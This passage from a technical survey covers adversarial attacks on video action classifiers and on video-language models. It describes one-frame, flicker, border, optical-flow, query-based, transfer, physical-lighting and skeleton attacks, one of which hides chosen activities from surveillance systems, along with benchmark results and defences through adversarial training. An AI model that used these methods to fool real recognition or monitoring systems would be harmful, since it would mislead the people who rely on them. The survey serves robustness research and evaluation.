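The third network, ir-CSN, skips no frames in its first layers, and its frames are all about equally vulnerable, with a slight rise at both ends. Even the least vulnerable position still gave a fooling rate of 75.4% at ε = 16.

Skipped frames and unequal weights explain which frame is weakest in I3D and SlowFast, but they don't fully explain why changing one frame is enough. If a network labelled each frame separately and took a majority vote, changing one frame in 32 would matter only when the vote was nearly tied. These networks instead combine features from all the frames into one set of scores. Nothing in the design limits how much one frame can contribute, so a frame with very strong false evidence can apparently outweigh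 31 clean ones.

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, give further evidence that these networks need little motion information. They took 1,900 videos that four networks all classified correctly and replaced every frame of each video with a copy of one frame. The networks still gave the correct label for 62% to 69% of these frozen videos. This fits the idea that appearance in one moment can decide the label, although here the copies filled the whole clip, so no other frames conflicted with them.

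The same researchers tested how much an attack gains from coordinating its changes across frames. They used a budget of 4/255 and changed all frames:

| How the attacker computes the change | Accuracy left, across the four networks |
| --- | --- |
| All frames together | 0.3–8.3% |
| Each frame separately, then combined | 1.0–11.8% |
| One pattern repeated in every frame | 8.3–27.5% |

Computing the change to each frame separately works almost as well as computing all the changes together. Using the same pattern on every frame weakens the attack more, but the classifier still gets most of the videos wrong.

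An altered frame is on screen for only 33 or 40 milliseconds, depending on the frame rate. In *Just One Moment*, 15 people watched pairs of original and altered videos, made from four source videos, and reported whether they noticed a difference. They reported a difference less often for the one-frame attack than for pairs of identical videos. They could often spot the larger changes when they saw the altered frame as a still image. The test was small, but it is plausible that changes are harder to notice in a moving video than in a still image.

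The attacker needs to know which frames the network will sample. If a test averages scores over ten clips, the attacker would probably also have to change a frame in most of them. To attack without knowing the timing, Hwang, Kim and colleagues computed one change that works on any video and inserted it into four of every 32 frames. They chose the four positions so that one always lands on a frame where I3D or SlowFast is vulnerable. With a change computed from 1,000 videos, the fooling rate exceeded 70% in every setting they tried. But these changes used budgets of 32 to 64 levels, well above the usual 8.

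### A colour flicker

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), by contrast, change every frame but add the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame. The attacker therefore chooses only $3T$ numbers for a clip of $T$ frames, one each for red, green and blue in every frame. The version of I3D they attacked takes 90 frames at 224 × 224, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers instead of the 13.5 million needed to change each pixel separately.

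The optimiser minimises a classification loss plus two penalties, with separate weights for each:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial t}\right\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 \delta}{\partial t^2}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The thickness penalty, $D_1$, keeps the offsets small, and the roughness penalty, $D_2$, discourages sudden reversals and differences between neighbouring frames. The classification loss drops to zero once a wrong label beats the correct one by a set margin, after which the optimiser only makes the flicker smaller and smoother.

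A repeating four-frame flicker with offsets of +4, −4, +4, −4 in all three colours has a thickness penalty of 16 and a roughness penalty of 320. If the offsets are instead +4, +4, −4, −4, the thickness penalty is still 16, but the roughness penalty falls to 96 because the flicker changes sign half as often.

The two penalties can conflict. For one juggling video, minimising thickness alone gave an average offset of 2.97% of the pixel range, and minimising roughness alone gave 7.45%. Pony and colleagues found the second flicker less noticeable even though it was more than twice as thick.

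A flicker computed for a single video fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of about 1% of the pixel range, or 2.5 levels. A universal flicker, one pattern for all videos, needed far larger offsets. Pony and colleagues capped the largest offset at four different sizes and compared the universal flicker with random ones:

| Largest offset, share of pixel range | Best random flicker on I3D | Universal flicker on I3D |
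| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (13 levels) | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% (26 levels) | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% (38 levels) | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% (51 levels) | 48.0% | 93.0% |

At the largest size, a random flicker fools the network on almost half the videos. Some of the 93% therefore reflects poor tolerance of changing light, and an ordinary faulty lamp might also cause errors.

Pony and colleagues say that people may not notice the flicker in some cases. The 15 viewers in *Just One Moment* detected it easily, but were much worse at detecting the one-frame attack. A per-pixel budget doesn't capture this difference, since people are sensitive to brightness that changes over time.

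### Borders, patches and added frames

Some attacks drop the limit on how far a value may move and restrict the area instead. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, put a thin border around each frame and left the picture itself untouched. They computed one border from the training set by raising the classifier's loss over many videos, and then used it on every frame of every test video. Applying it takes almost no computation. The classifier was a 3D network on UCF101 with 16-frame clips at 112 × 112:

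| Border | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 84.9% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| Random noise | 82.6% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial | 65.8% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

Accuracy without a border was 86.0%. Black and random borders reduced it only slightly, so the damage comes from the pattern and not from having a border. A 4-pixel border adds 1,856 pixels to a picture of 12,544 and enlarges the input to 120 × 120, which not every classifier accepts. On ImageNet photographs, shrinking the bordered picture back to its original size raised accuracy from 11% to 56% for a 1-pixel border, but accuracy with a 4-pixel border was still only about 1%.

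Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, computed a separate border for each video, placing it over the outer pixels. They used PGD with a mask:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + m \cdot \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right) \right)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the attacker may change pixels and 0 elsewhere. Setting $m$ to 1 inside a rectangle gives a patch attack, and setting it to 1 at random pixels gives what Lo and Patel call a salt-and-pepper attack.

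The size of the altered area matters when comparing results. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020) uses borders 10 pixels wide on UCF101 and lets each pixel value in them change to any level, in five steps of 70 levels each. On a 112 × 112 frame, such a border would cover 4,080 pixels, almost a third of the picture. Its salt-and-pepper attack alters 100 pixels per frame, which would be 0.8% of a frame that size. Kinfu and Vidal set a patch's area as a share $r$ of the frame and multiply the frame's height and width by $\sqrt{r}$ to get the patch's dimensions, so a 10% patch on a 112 × 112 frame is about 35 pixels square.

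The original patch attack on images searches for the patch location with the highest loss. Lo and Patel skipped this search to save computation and placed the rectangle at random in each frame. A model is therefore likely to be more accurate under their randomly placed patches than under well-placed ones.

*Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) applies the border idea to time. The attacker adds a few frames to the end of the video, disguised as something like a "thanks for watching" card, and perturbs only those. The attack can work only if the classifier samples some of the added frames, so it would fail against a system that takes a single clip from the middle of the video.

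### Attacks through optical flow

A two-stream classifier poses an extra problem because its motion network takes optical flow instead of video frames, and the usual programs for computing flow don't provide a usable gradient. An attacker could work out how the flow should change, but not which pixels to alter to produce that change.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, got around this with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow. Because FlowNet2 is differentiable, the gradient can run from the label back through the motion network and the flow to the frames. Each frame except the first and last affects two flow fields, one with the frame before it and one with the frame after. The gradient for frame $x_n$ adds both contributions:

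$$\nabla_{x_n} L = J_{n-1}^{\top}\,\nabla_{V_{n-1}} L + K_n^{\top}\,\nabla_{V_n} L$$

$L$ is the classification loss and $V_n$ is the flow between frames $n$ and $n+1$. The matrices $J_{n-1}$ and $K_n$ come from FlowNet2 and contain the derivatives of $V_{n-1}$ and $V_n$, respectively, with respect to the pixels of frame $n$.

They tried three attacks on stacks of 11 frames from UCF101. The simplest changes every frame in one step of size ε. The other two change one frame at a time, starting with the frame that has the largest average gradient, and stop as soon as the label is wrong. One of these computes the gradient only at the start, and the other recomputes it after every frame. Accuracy fell as follows:

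| ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | All frames, one step | Frame by frame, same gradient | Frame by frame, new gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.005 | 25.7% | 25.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.015 | 23.6% | 22.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.035 | 12.9% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

The successful frame-by-frame attacks changed only two or three of the 11 frames on average. With new gradients, over 40% of the successful attacks needed to change only one frame, which agrees with the later one-frame results on different networks.

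Most of the videos that survived the one-step attack at 0.005 were close to a wrong label that the attack had failed to find. When Inkawhich and colleagues recomputed the gradient at the same 0.005, only 3.8% of stacks were still correctly classified, as the last column of their results shows. This is evidence against their suggestion that the surviving videos mostly lay far from any wrong label, which they made after noticing that the one-step attack did most of its damage at 0.005. As with a bad step size, a tester who used only the weaker attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

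They attacked only the motion network and argued that fooling it compromises the whole classifier. That doesn't quite follow, since a two-stream classifier also uses scores from the network that takes colour frames. But an attacker with the weights can attack that network directly too, and could in principle optimise one change against both.

The choice of flow program makes a large difference. Inkawhich and colleagues also tested frames altered using FlowNet2 on a classifier that computes flow with TV-L1, one of the traditional programs. The one-step attack lowered that classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to only 65.3% at ε = 0.005, but to 29.8% at ε = 0.035. An attacker who knows every weight of such a classifier still has to guess the gradient of the flow step, so its higher accuracy may be due more to a poor guess than to real resistance.

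## Attacking a video classifier without its weights, or through the filmed scene

An attacker who lacks a classifier's weights can't compute the gradient that PGD follows. But if the classifier returns scores for submitted videos, the attacker can estimate the gradient from those scores. They can also use a transfer attack or alter the scene before the camera records it.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

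The simplest way to estimate the gradient without the weights is finite differences. The attacker changes one value in the clip slightly, queries the classifier, and divides the change in the loss by the change in the value, which gives one entry of the gradient. A 32-frame colour clip at 224 × 224 has about 4.8 million values, so a single PGD step would need 4.8 million queries. At ten queries per second, the step would take more than five days.

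Natural evolution strategies, or NES, changes every value at once. The attacker draws $m$ random patterns $\delta_k$, tries each pattern and its negative at a small scale σ, and combines the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[L(x+\sigma\delta_k)-L(x-\sigma\delta_k)\bigr]\,\delta_k$$

A pattern gets a positive weight in the estimate if the loss rises along it. The estimate takes only $2m$ queries, but it is very rough. When $m$ is much smaller than the number of values $n$, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, where 0 means the two directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same.

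With 96 queries, $m$ is 48, and the similarity is about 0.125 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.003 for the 4.8-million-value clip. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a measured value of 0.0030 for an estimator of this kind. An attack can still succeed with such a poor estimate because the random errors partly cancel over many steps. But each step uses more queries, which the classifier's owner may charge for or notice.

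### V-BAD: patterns borrowed from image models

Jiang and colleagues' attack, V-BAD, reduces the number of unknowns. It first runs each frame through three public image networks trained on ImageNet and computes a change to the frame that pushes the networks' internal features towards those of random noise. It keeps only the sign of each change, leaving a pattern of +1s and −1s.

V-BAD then cuts the pattern for each frame into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and uses NES to estimate one weight per patch. A 32-frame clip therefore needs 2,048 weights instead of 4.8 million separate values. Each estimate takes 48 queries. The attack adds a patch's pattern if doing so lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and reverses the pattern if adding it raises that confidence. When the PGD step uses only signs, the size of the weight has no effect.

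The borrowed pattern is useless without this correction, which raised its cosine similarity to the true gradient from about −0.0003 to 0.0047. This would make sense if the image networks often produce the right pattern within a patch but don't reliably give it the right sign.

V-BAD receives only the top label and its probability from the classifier. This complicates targeted attacks, because the classifier returns the target label's probability only while that label is on top. The attack therefore starts from a video that belongs to the target class and gradually moves it towards the original video, keeping the target label on top.

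Jiang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 levels, and 300,000 queries per video. They attacked I3D and a recurrent classifier:

| Classifier and dataset | Untargeted: average queries | Success | Targeted: average queries | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I3D, UCF101 | 3,642 | 100% | 60,687 | 98.0% |
| I3D, HMDB51 | 1,152 | 100% | 34,260 | 96.8% |
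| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 100% | 54,528 | 100% |
| Recurrent, UCF101 | 784 | 100% | 84,294 | 93.1% |
| Recurrent, HMDB51 | 197 | 100% | 44,944 | 98.0% |
| Recurrent, Kinetics-400 | 293 | 100% | 70,897 | 97.0% |

Targeted attacks took between 17 and 242 times as many queries as untargeted ones. Estimating every pixel value separately took 11,571 queries for an untargeted attack on I3D with UCF101, about three times as many as V-BAD took.

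These averages can be misleading because they leave out failed attacks. In a smaller test on 20 UCF101 classes, replacing the borrowed pattern with +1 everywhere raised the average only from 49,797 queries to 51,786, but success fell from 100% to 70%. If each failure counts as 300,000 queries, the average for the fixed pattern rises to about 126,000.

### Noise shaped by motion

*Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the video's own motion to shape the random patterns. The attack takes a motion map from optical flow or from the motion data in a compressed video file. It uses each pixel's two motion values as coordinates to look up a value in a field of random noise, so pixels that move in the same way get the same noise. For example, if the map holds (4, 5) at position (1, 1), the new pattern at (1, 1) gets the noise value from (4, 5).

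The attack keeps a running estimate $g$ of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at a time. With $r$ as the motion-shaped noise and $\eta$, $\delta$ and $c$ as small constants, the correction is:

$$g \leftarrow g + \eta\,\frac{L(x+c(g+\delta r))-L(x+c(g-\delta r))}{\delta c}\,r$$

Here $L$ is the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score, so the attack moves the video against $g$ to close it. Computing $L$ requires the highest other score, which V-BAD doesn't need.

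On an I3D network, the loss fell faster with this noise than with independent noise in each frame or one noise pattern repeated in every frame. It isn't clear that motion is the reason, because the sampler draws its maps at random from the whole video, so a frame often gets a map from a different moment. The advantage might come partly from giving large groups of pixels the same noise, which leaves fewer independent values to estimate. Neither comparison separates these explanations. Motion maps from an unrelated video would be a better test.

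### Learning which regions and frames to alter

In 2025, Ramesh Babu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with a numerical reward, to choose which parts of a video to alter. One network picks the frames. A second picks a large patch in each chosen frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds a distortion of fixed strength there, such as random noise, blur or dead pixels, and queries the classifier.

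Both networks receive a higher reward when the classifier's confidence in the original label falls. The attack also rewards choosing few frames that represent the whole video, and choosing patches that contain objects or motion. It repeats this process until the classifier mislabels the video, then removes any unnecessary distortions.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues compared the attack with both earlier methods on four classifiers, with a stated limit of 10,000 queries. TSN and TSM build on networks for single images, while C3D and SlowFast use 3D convolutions. The average queries and success rates on UCF101 were:

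| Classifier | V-BAD | Motion-excited sampler | Reinforcement learning, noise | Reinforcement learning, dead pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSM | 2,803; 84% | 5,187; 83% | 865; 84% | 306; 94% |
| TSN | 2,450; 84% | 4,744; 78% | 886; 94% | 373; 96% |
| C3D | 4,890; 75% | 8,132; 62% | 2,829; 96% | 2,602; 81% |
| SlowFast | 4,089; 77% | 5,166; 77% | 852; 86% | 419; 94% |

The motion-excited sampler took more queries than V-BAD on all four classifiers, and did so again in the HMDB51 tests. This is evidence against a general advantage from motion-shaped noise, although the results have some problems. Average queries for some competing attacks exceed the 10,000 limit, with one reaching 14,160. The three perturbation sizes reported for the new attack against C3D on HMDB51 are identical to those for TSM, which suggests a copying error.

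The reinforcement-learning attack's low query counts are averages over test videos, and they also leave out the many queries needed to train its networks on the target classifier's responses. Ramesh Babu and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, about 9,300 videos for UCF101 before they removed those the classifier got wrong. Even at 300 queries each, 9,000 videos would require 2.7 million queries. An attacker with thousands of videos to disguise might accept that, but one with a single video would do better with V-BAD.

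AstFocus, a 2023 attack that also uses reinforcement learning to select frames and regions, succeeded on 90% to 99% of the UCF101 videos with 1,138 to 4,224 queries. The newer attack therefore improves more clearly on the number of queries per test video than on the success rate.

### Attacks computed on another model

A transfer attack needs only a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker has, and doesn't query the target. It works to the extent that the surrogate and the target respond to the same features.

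The surrogate can be an image network, as Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen and colleagues showed in the 2022 paper *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*. Their attack changes each frame so that the image network's internal features differ as much as possible from those of the clean frame, then reassembles the frames into a video. Its average success rate against video classifiers was about 78% on Kinetics-400 and 66% on UCF101.

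The result fits Hwang and colleagues' earlier finding that computing changes frame by frame works almost as well as computing them for the whole clip. It also means that secret weights and query limits protect a video classifier less than one might expect.

A change computed on another video classifier can overfit to the moments that surrogate weights most, which differ from one classifier to another. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, another 2022 paper from the same group, addresses this by combining gradients from copies of the clip shifted in time.

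### Video-language models

Two benchmarks from 2025 used transfer attacks to test video-language models.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about actions, attributes, counting, objects and spatial relations in real and computer-generated videos. The researchers had already removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the video. They used three surrogate models, InternVideo2Chat, VideoChat2 and VideoLLaVA, to craft the attacks, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels. The attack pushed both the visual features and the language model's final internal state away from their values on the clean video.

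This produced 3,000 pairs of clean and altered videos. The researchers kept the 1,523 pairs for which the surrogate answered correctly on the clean video and wrongly on the altered one. They then tested 19 other models on these pairs.

The attack had succeeded on 85% to 94% of videos for the surrogates, but average accuracy on the other 19 models fell by only 2.2 percentage points, and by 1.7 points on questions about actions. Potter and colleagues conclude that the changes are fairly specific to the model they came from. The test shows that these changes transfer poorly, but not how the 19 models would do against an attack computed on them directly.

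Potter and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family usually lost less accuracy. Larger models may be more robust, or they may just differ more from the surrogates. Attacking small and large models directly would help separate the two explanations.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, used a larger budget of 16/255 but altered only selected frames. Their classification test had 100 videos. A few results from both benchmarks show the range:

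| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potter and colleagues | InternVL2.5-78B | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Potter and colleagues | GPT-4o | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Potter and colleagues | Nova Pro | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69% | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | ShareGPT4Video-8B | 41% | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 54% |
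| Wang and colleagues | Long-LLaVA-7B | 40% | 43% |
| Wang and colleagues | Video-ChatGPT-7B | 1% | 1% |

Of the 16 models in Wang and colleagues' classification table, three did better under attack, two stayed the same and 11 did worse. They suggest that adversarial training might explain the improvements. A simpler explanation is that the attack barely transferred and a few answers changed by chance. Claude 4 Sonnet's gain, for example, is a net change of two answers out of 100 videos.

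A model's accuracy against the strongest attack within the budget can't exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a video unchanged. If accuracy rises under an attack, that attack isn't the strongest one, since leaving at least some of the videos unchanged would have been more effective.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues rank the models by the average drop in accuracy and three related measures. Video-ChatGPT-7B ranks as the most robust, although it classified only one video in 100 correctly both before and after the attack. Its precision, one of the other measures, rose from 15% to 33%. A model that gets almost everything wrong has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop indicates robustness only if accuracy was high before the attack.

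The captioning task in the same benchmark did produce some large drops. ShareGPT4Video-8B fell from 43% to 24% and LLaVA-Video-7B from 66% to 49%, while VideoLLaMA3-7B stayed at 66%. Small changes computed on other models can therefore harm some video-language models. But neither benchmark shows that the models with small drops would resist a direct attack.

### Changing the light in a room

All the attacks described so far alter a digital video, so the attacker needs access to the file or to the connection between the camera and the classifier. An attack on the filmed scene needs neither, but it gives the attacker much less control over the pixel values that reach the classifier.

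The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues, which adds one colour offset to every pixel in a frame, is a natural candidate for a physical attack because a lamp can roughly imitate it. The digital offset changes a black jacket and a white wall by the same number of levels, whereas a lamp adds light in proportion to what each surface reflects. A wall that reflects 80% of the added light returns 16 times as much of it to the camera as a jacket that reflects 5%. The camera may then remove part of the effect by adjusting its exposure or colour balance.

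The attacker also can't know when the classifier's next clip starts, so Pony and colleagues computed a repeating flicker that works from any starting point.

In a test in a real room, a coloured LED bulb lit the scene while a camera recorded it, which showed that the attack is physically possible. The universal flicker's fooling rates were measured by adding the flicker to stored videos, so they don't measure how often a lamp would succeed, especially in a room with daylight or other lamps.

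In the 2018 paper *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Neupane and colleagues attacked a classifier that continuously processes live video, as in a surveillance system. They trained a generator network to produce one short perturbation that works on many videos, and repeated it in a loop.

If the perturbation lasts 16 frames, a clip might start at the perturbation's fifth frame and contain frames 5 to 16 followed by frames 1 to 4. The training therefore had to make the perturbation work in every rotation. It also aimed to make the classifier mislabel chosen activities while leaving its labels for other activities mostly unchanged. An operator would be less likely to notice a system that failed only on the activities the attacker wanted to hide.

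The attack caused misclassification rates above 80% for the chosen activities. Applying the same perturbation to every frame was often enough, so an attacker wouldn't have to time it to the video. But Li and colleagues added the perturbations digitally to recorded videos. "Real-time" refers to the type of classifier they had in mind, and the experiments don't show that anyone could produce these pixel patterns with objects or lights in a room.

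### Attacks on skeleton data

Some action recognition models take the positions of a person's joints over time as input instead of video frames. These positions come from a depth camera or from software that estimates them from video. A motion of 64 frames with 25 joints and three coordinates per joint has 4,800 values, about a thousandth of the 4.8 million in the clip.

An attacker who alters skeleton data has far fewer values to search, but also less room to hide a change. Moving a wrist 2 cm away from the elbow makes a 25 cm forearm 8% longer. Shifting a joint by 1 cm in alternating directions at 30 frames per second adds an acceleration of 36 metres per second squared, nearly four times that of gravity, which would look like a violent tremor. A limit on how much each value can change would allow both, so attacks on skeleton data need other limits.

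SMART, from the 2021 paper *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, is mainly a white-box attack. It combines the classification loss with a penalty for changing bone lengths and for making the motion differ too much from the original.

*BASAR: Black-box Attack on Skeletal Action Recognition*, which Diao, Shao and colleagues published the same year, describes an attack that needs only the label the model returns. Without scores, an attacker can't tell whether a small change has made the correct label slightly less likely. BASAR therefore starts from a motion that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original.

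Suppose the attacker wants a model to label a kick as a throw. BASAR starts with a real throw and repeats three operations:

1. It makes a random change to explore the boundary between the two labels.
2. It moves the motion closer to the kick, and takes a smaller step if the model stops labelling it as a throw.
3. It replaces the result with a nearby motion that a human body could plausibly perform, while keeping the wrong label.

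The third operation works with joint angles instead of positions. Changing an elbow's angle moves the wrist along an arc, so the forearm stays the same length. BASAR also keeps the angles within human limits and penalises unnatural accelerations. By the end, the motion should look to a person like the original kick, although the model still labels it as a throw.

In studies by Diao and colleagues, human viewers had difficulty telling the altered motions from the originals. This is more direct evidence that the changes are hard to notice than a small numerical distance, because people are very sensitive to unnatural movement. They also found that many adversarial motions were physically plausible, so a defence that only rejects impossible skeletons would miss them.

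*TASAR: Transfer-based Attack on Skeletal Action Recognition* (2024) presents an attack on models that the attacker can't query. Earlier attacks on skeleton data transferred poorly from the surrogate, the model used to craft the perturbation, to other models. Diao, Wu and colleagues attributed this partly to the surrogate's loss changing very sharply with small changes in the input, so that a perturbation could exploit a narrow peak in the loss that other models don't share. TASAR smooths the loss by combining gradients from many slightly different versions of the surrogate. It also accounts for how the motion changes over time.

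These three attacks alter joint coordinates after the system has measured them, rather than changing how a person moves in front of the camera. To carry out the same attacks through a filmed scene, someone would have to reproduce centimetre-scale changes with their own body or fool the software that locates the joints.

One published defence is BEAT, from the 2022 paper *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*. BEAT leaves an existing model's weights unchanged and trains a small additional component on clean and adversarial motions, which makes it practical for someone who can't retrain the original model. It averages the outputs of several versions of that component, so an attacker has to fool the average rather than one fixed model. However, an adaptive attacker could compute gradients through that average.

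## Training a video classifier to resist attacks

Adversarial training can be applied to video without new theory. On UCF101 it has raised accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255 from about 2% to between 20% and 30%, but it lowered clean accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. Some published figures are much higher, but several of them were measured under weaker attacks or attacks that didn't account for part of the defence. Researchers have also certified the robustness of video classifiers, but only against changes far smaller than attackers normally use.

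### Training with a fixed budget

Kinfu and Vidal used a 3D ResNeXt-101, a deep 3D convolutional network. They started from weights trained on Kinetics-700, which has more than 650,000 videos, and fine-tuned the network on UCF101. They then trained five versions against PGD with different budgets and step sizes. Every test used PGD with the best step size for its budget, so a weak test attack is unlikely to explain the differences. Budgets and steps are in levels out of 255:

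| Training attack | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| ε = 8, best step (about 1.8) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| ε = 8, half the best step | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| ε = 8, step 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| ε = 4, step 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
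| ε = 12, step 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

At a test budget of 8, the best of these networks has a robust accuracy of 23.3%. That is ten times the figure for an undefended network, but the network still misclassifies more than three in four attacked videos.

Surprisingly, the network in the second row, trained with a step of 1.8, did worse at ε = 8 than the ones trained with steps that were too small or too large. The min-max formula requires training on the change that raises the loss most, and a step of 1.8 comes closest to finding it.

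The reason may be its low clean accuracy. The network classified only 28.8% of unaltered videos correctly, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Of the videos it got right, it still classified 48% correctly under the attack at ε = 8, compared with 36% for the network trained with a step of 8. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the few videos that a poor classifier gets right are probably the easy ones. Training with the strongest attack seems to have made the network more resistant to changes but kept it from learning the actions. At the start of training, such an attack causes the network to misclassify nearly every clip, which leaves few examples it can fit.

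Kinfu and Vidal also conclude that training works better with a smaller budget than the one used in the test, but their table gives little support for this. At a test budget of 8, training with a budget of 4 gave 19.9%, while training with 8 gave 23.3%. At a test budget of 12, training with 8 beat training with 12 by 0.1 points. The evidence for an imperfect step size is much stronger.

### Changing the budget during training

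If strong attacks stop the network from learning, starting with weak ones should help. Kinfu and Vidal tried this with curriculum training, which raises the attack budget from 0 to 12 during training. They also ran the schedule in reverse.

A third version, adaptive training, picks a budget at random from 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 12, and favours the budgets that currently cause the highest loss:

$$P(\varepsilon_i) = \frac{\sum_{n} L(x_n + \delta_n^{i},\, y_n)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{n} L(x_n + \delta_n^{j},\, y_n)}$$

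Here $\delta_n^i$ is the attack on video $n$ with budget $\varepsilon_i$. If three budgets caused total losses of 1, 2 and 5, training would pick them with probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. Kinfu and Vidal updated the probabilities every ten epochs, because computing them requires attacking the videos with every budget.

| Training budget | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
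| Fixed at 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Adaptive | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

The rising budget gave the best robust accuracy at every test budget, and its clean accuracy was only 3 points lower than the fixed budget's. The falling schedule covered the same range in the opposite order and did far worse. Forgetting could explain its low robustness, since training ended on clean videos, but not why its clean accuracy was only 47.8%. The strong attacks at the start apparently did damage that the easier training afterwards did not repair.

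Even the rising schedule overfits. Kinfu and Vidal found that the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training videos minus accuracy on validation videos, kept widening. The network was increasingly learning to resist attacks on the particular videos it trained on. UCF101 has only about 94 training videos per action, so more data might help.

Kinfu and Vidal attribute the widening gap to the stronger attacks. In their schedule, however, the attack budget and the number of training iterations rise together, and a network can overfit just because it trains for longer. A run of the same length with a constant budget would separate the two causes.

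### A generator that the attacker ignored

Kinfu and Vidal got their highest figures by putting a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. They train the generator to restore the original clip from an attacked one. Training penalises the squared difference between the generator's output and the original, and rewards the generator for fooling a discriminator, a third network that learns to distinguish restored clips from originals. In the full version, which they call generative adversarial training, they train the generator and the classifier together.

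| Defence | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising budget, no generator | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Generator with an undefended classifier | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Generator and classifier trained together | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% |

The 63.8% accuracy with a generator can't be compared with the 29.2% that was the best result without one, because only the 29.2% was measured against an attack on the whole defended system. In the 63.8% test, the attack followed the gradient of the classifier alone, and the generator then cleaned the attacked video. Kinfu and Vidal note that the generator "is not being attacked" because it serves as a preprocessing step.

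In the second row, the undefended classifier alone falls to 2.4% at ε = 8, so the other 57 points come entirely from the generator, which the attack ignored. An attacker with the weights could include the generator in the attack. It is an ordinary neural network, so PGD could compute the gradient through the classifier and then through the generator, though the pass would take somewhat longer. Kinfu and Vidal define their own training objective with this kind of attack.

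In another experiment, on 100 UCF101 videos, a version of the joint defence trained on several kinds of attack classified 79.3% of clean videos correctly, 81.9% under a patch attack and 86.6% under a border attack. The generator may handle attacked clips better than clean ones because it learned from attacked clips. Whatever the reason, accuracy was higher under attack than on clean videos, so these attacks did not test the system at its weakest.

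These experiments don't show how much of the 63.8% would remain under an attack through both networks. It might stay above 29.2%, since the joint training could have made the classifier itself more robust.

### Training against several kinds of attack

Attacks restricted to part of the video are easier to train against. Kinfu and Vidal trained a network without a generator on a mixture of patches, borders and attacks that alter one frame at a time. On the same 100 videos, it kept 92.6% clean accuracy and scored 67.5% under patches and 80.2% under borders, compared with 7% and 0% for the undefended network. A network can learn to ignore the edge of the picture without losing information about the action, but it can't ignore every pixel. Accuracy under a colour flicker, which the training left out, rose only from 42.3% to 53.1%.

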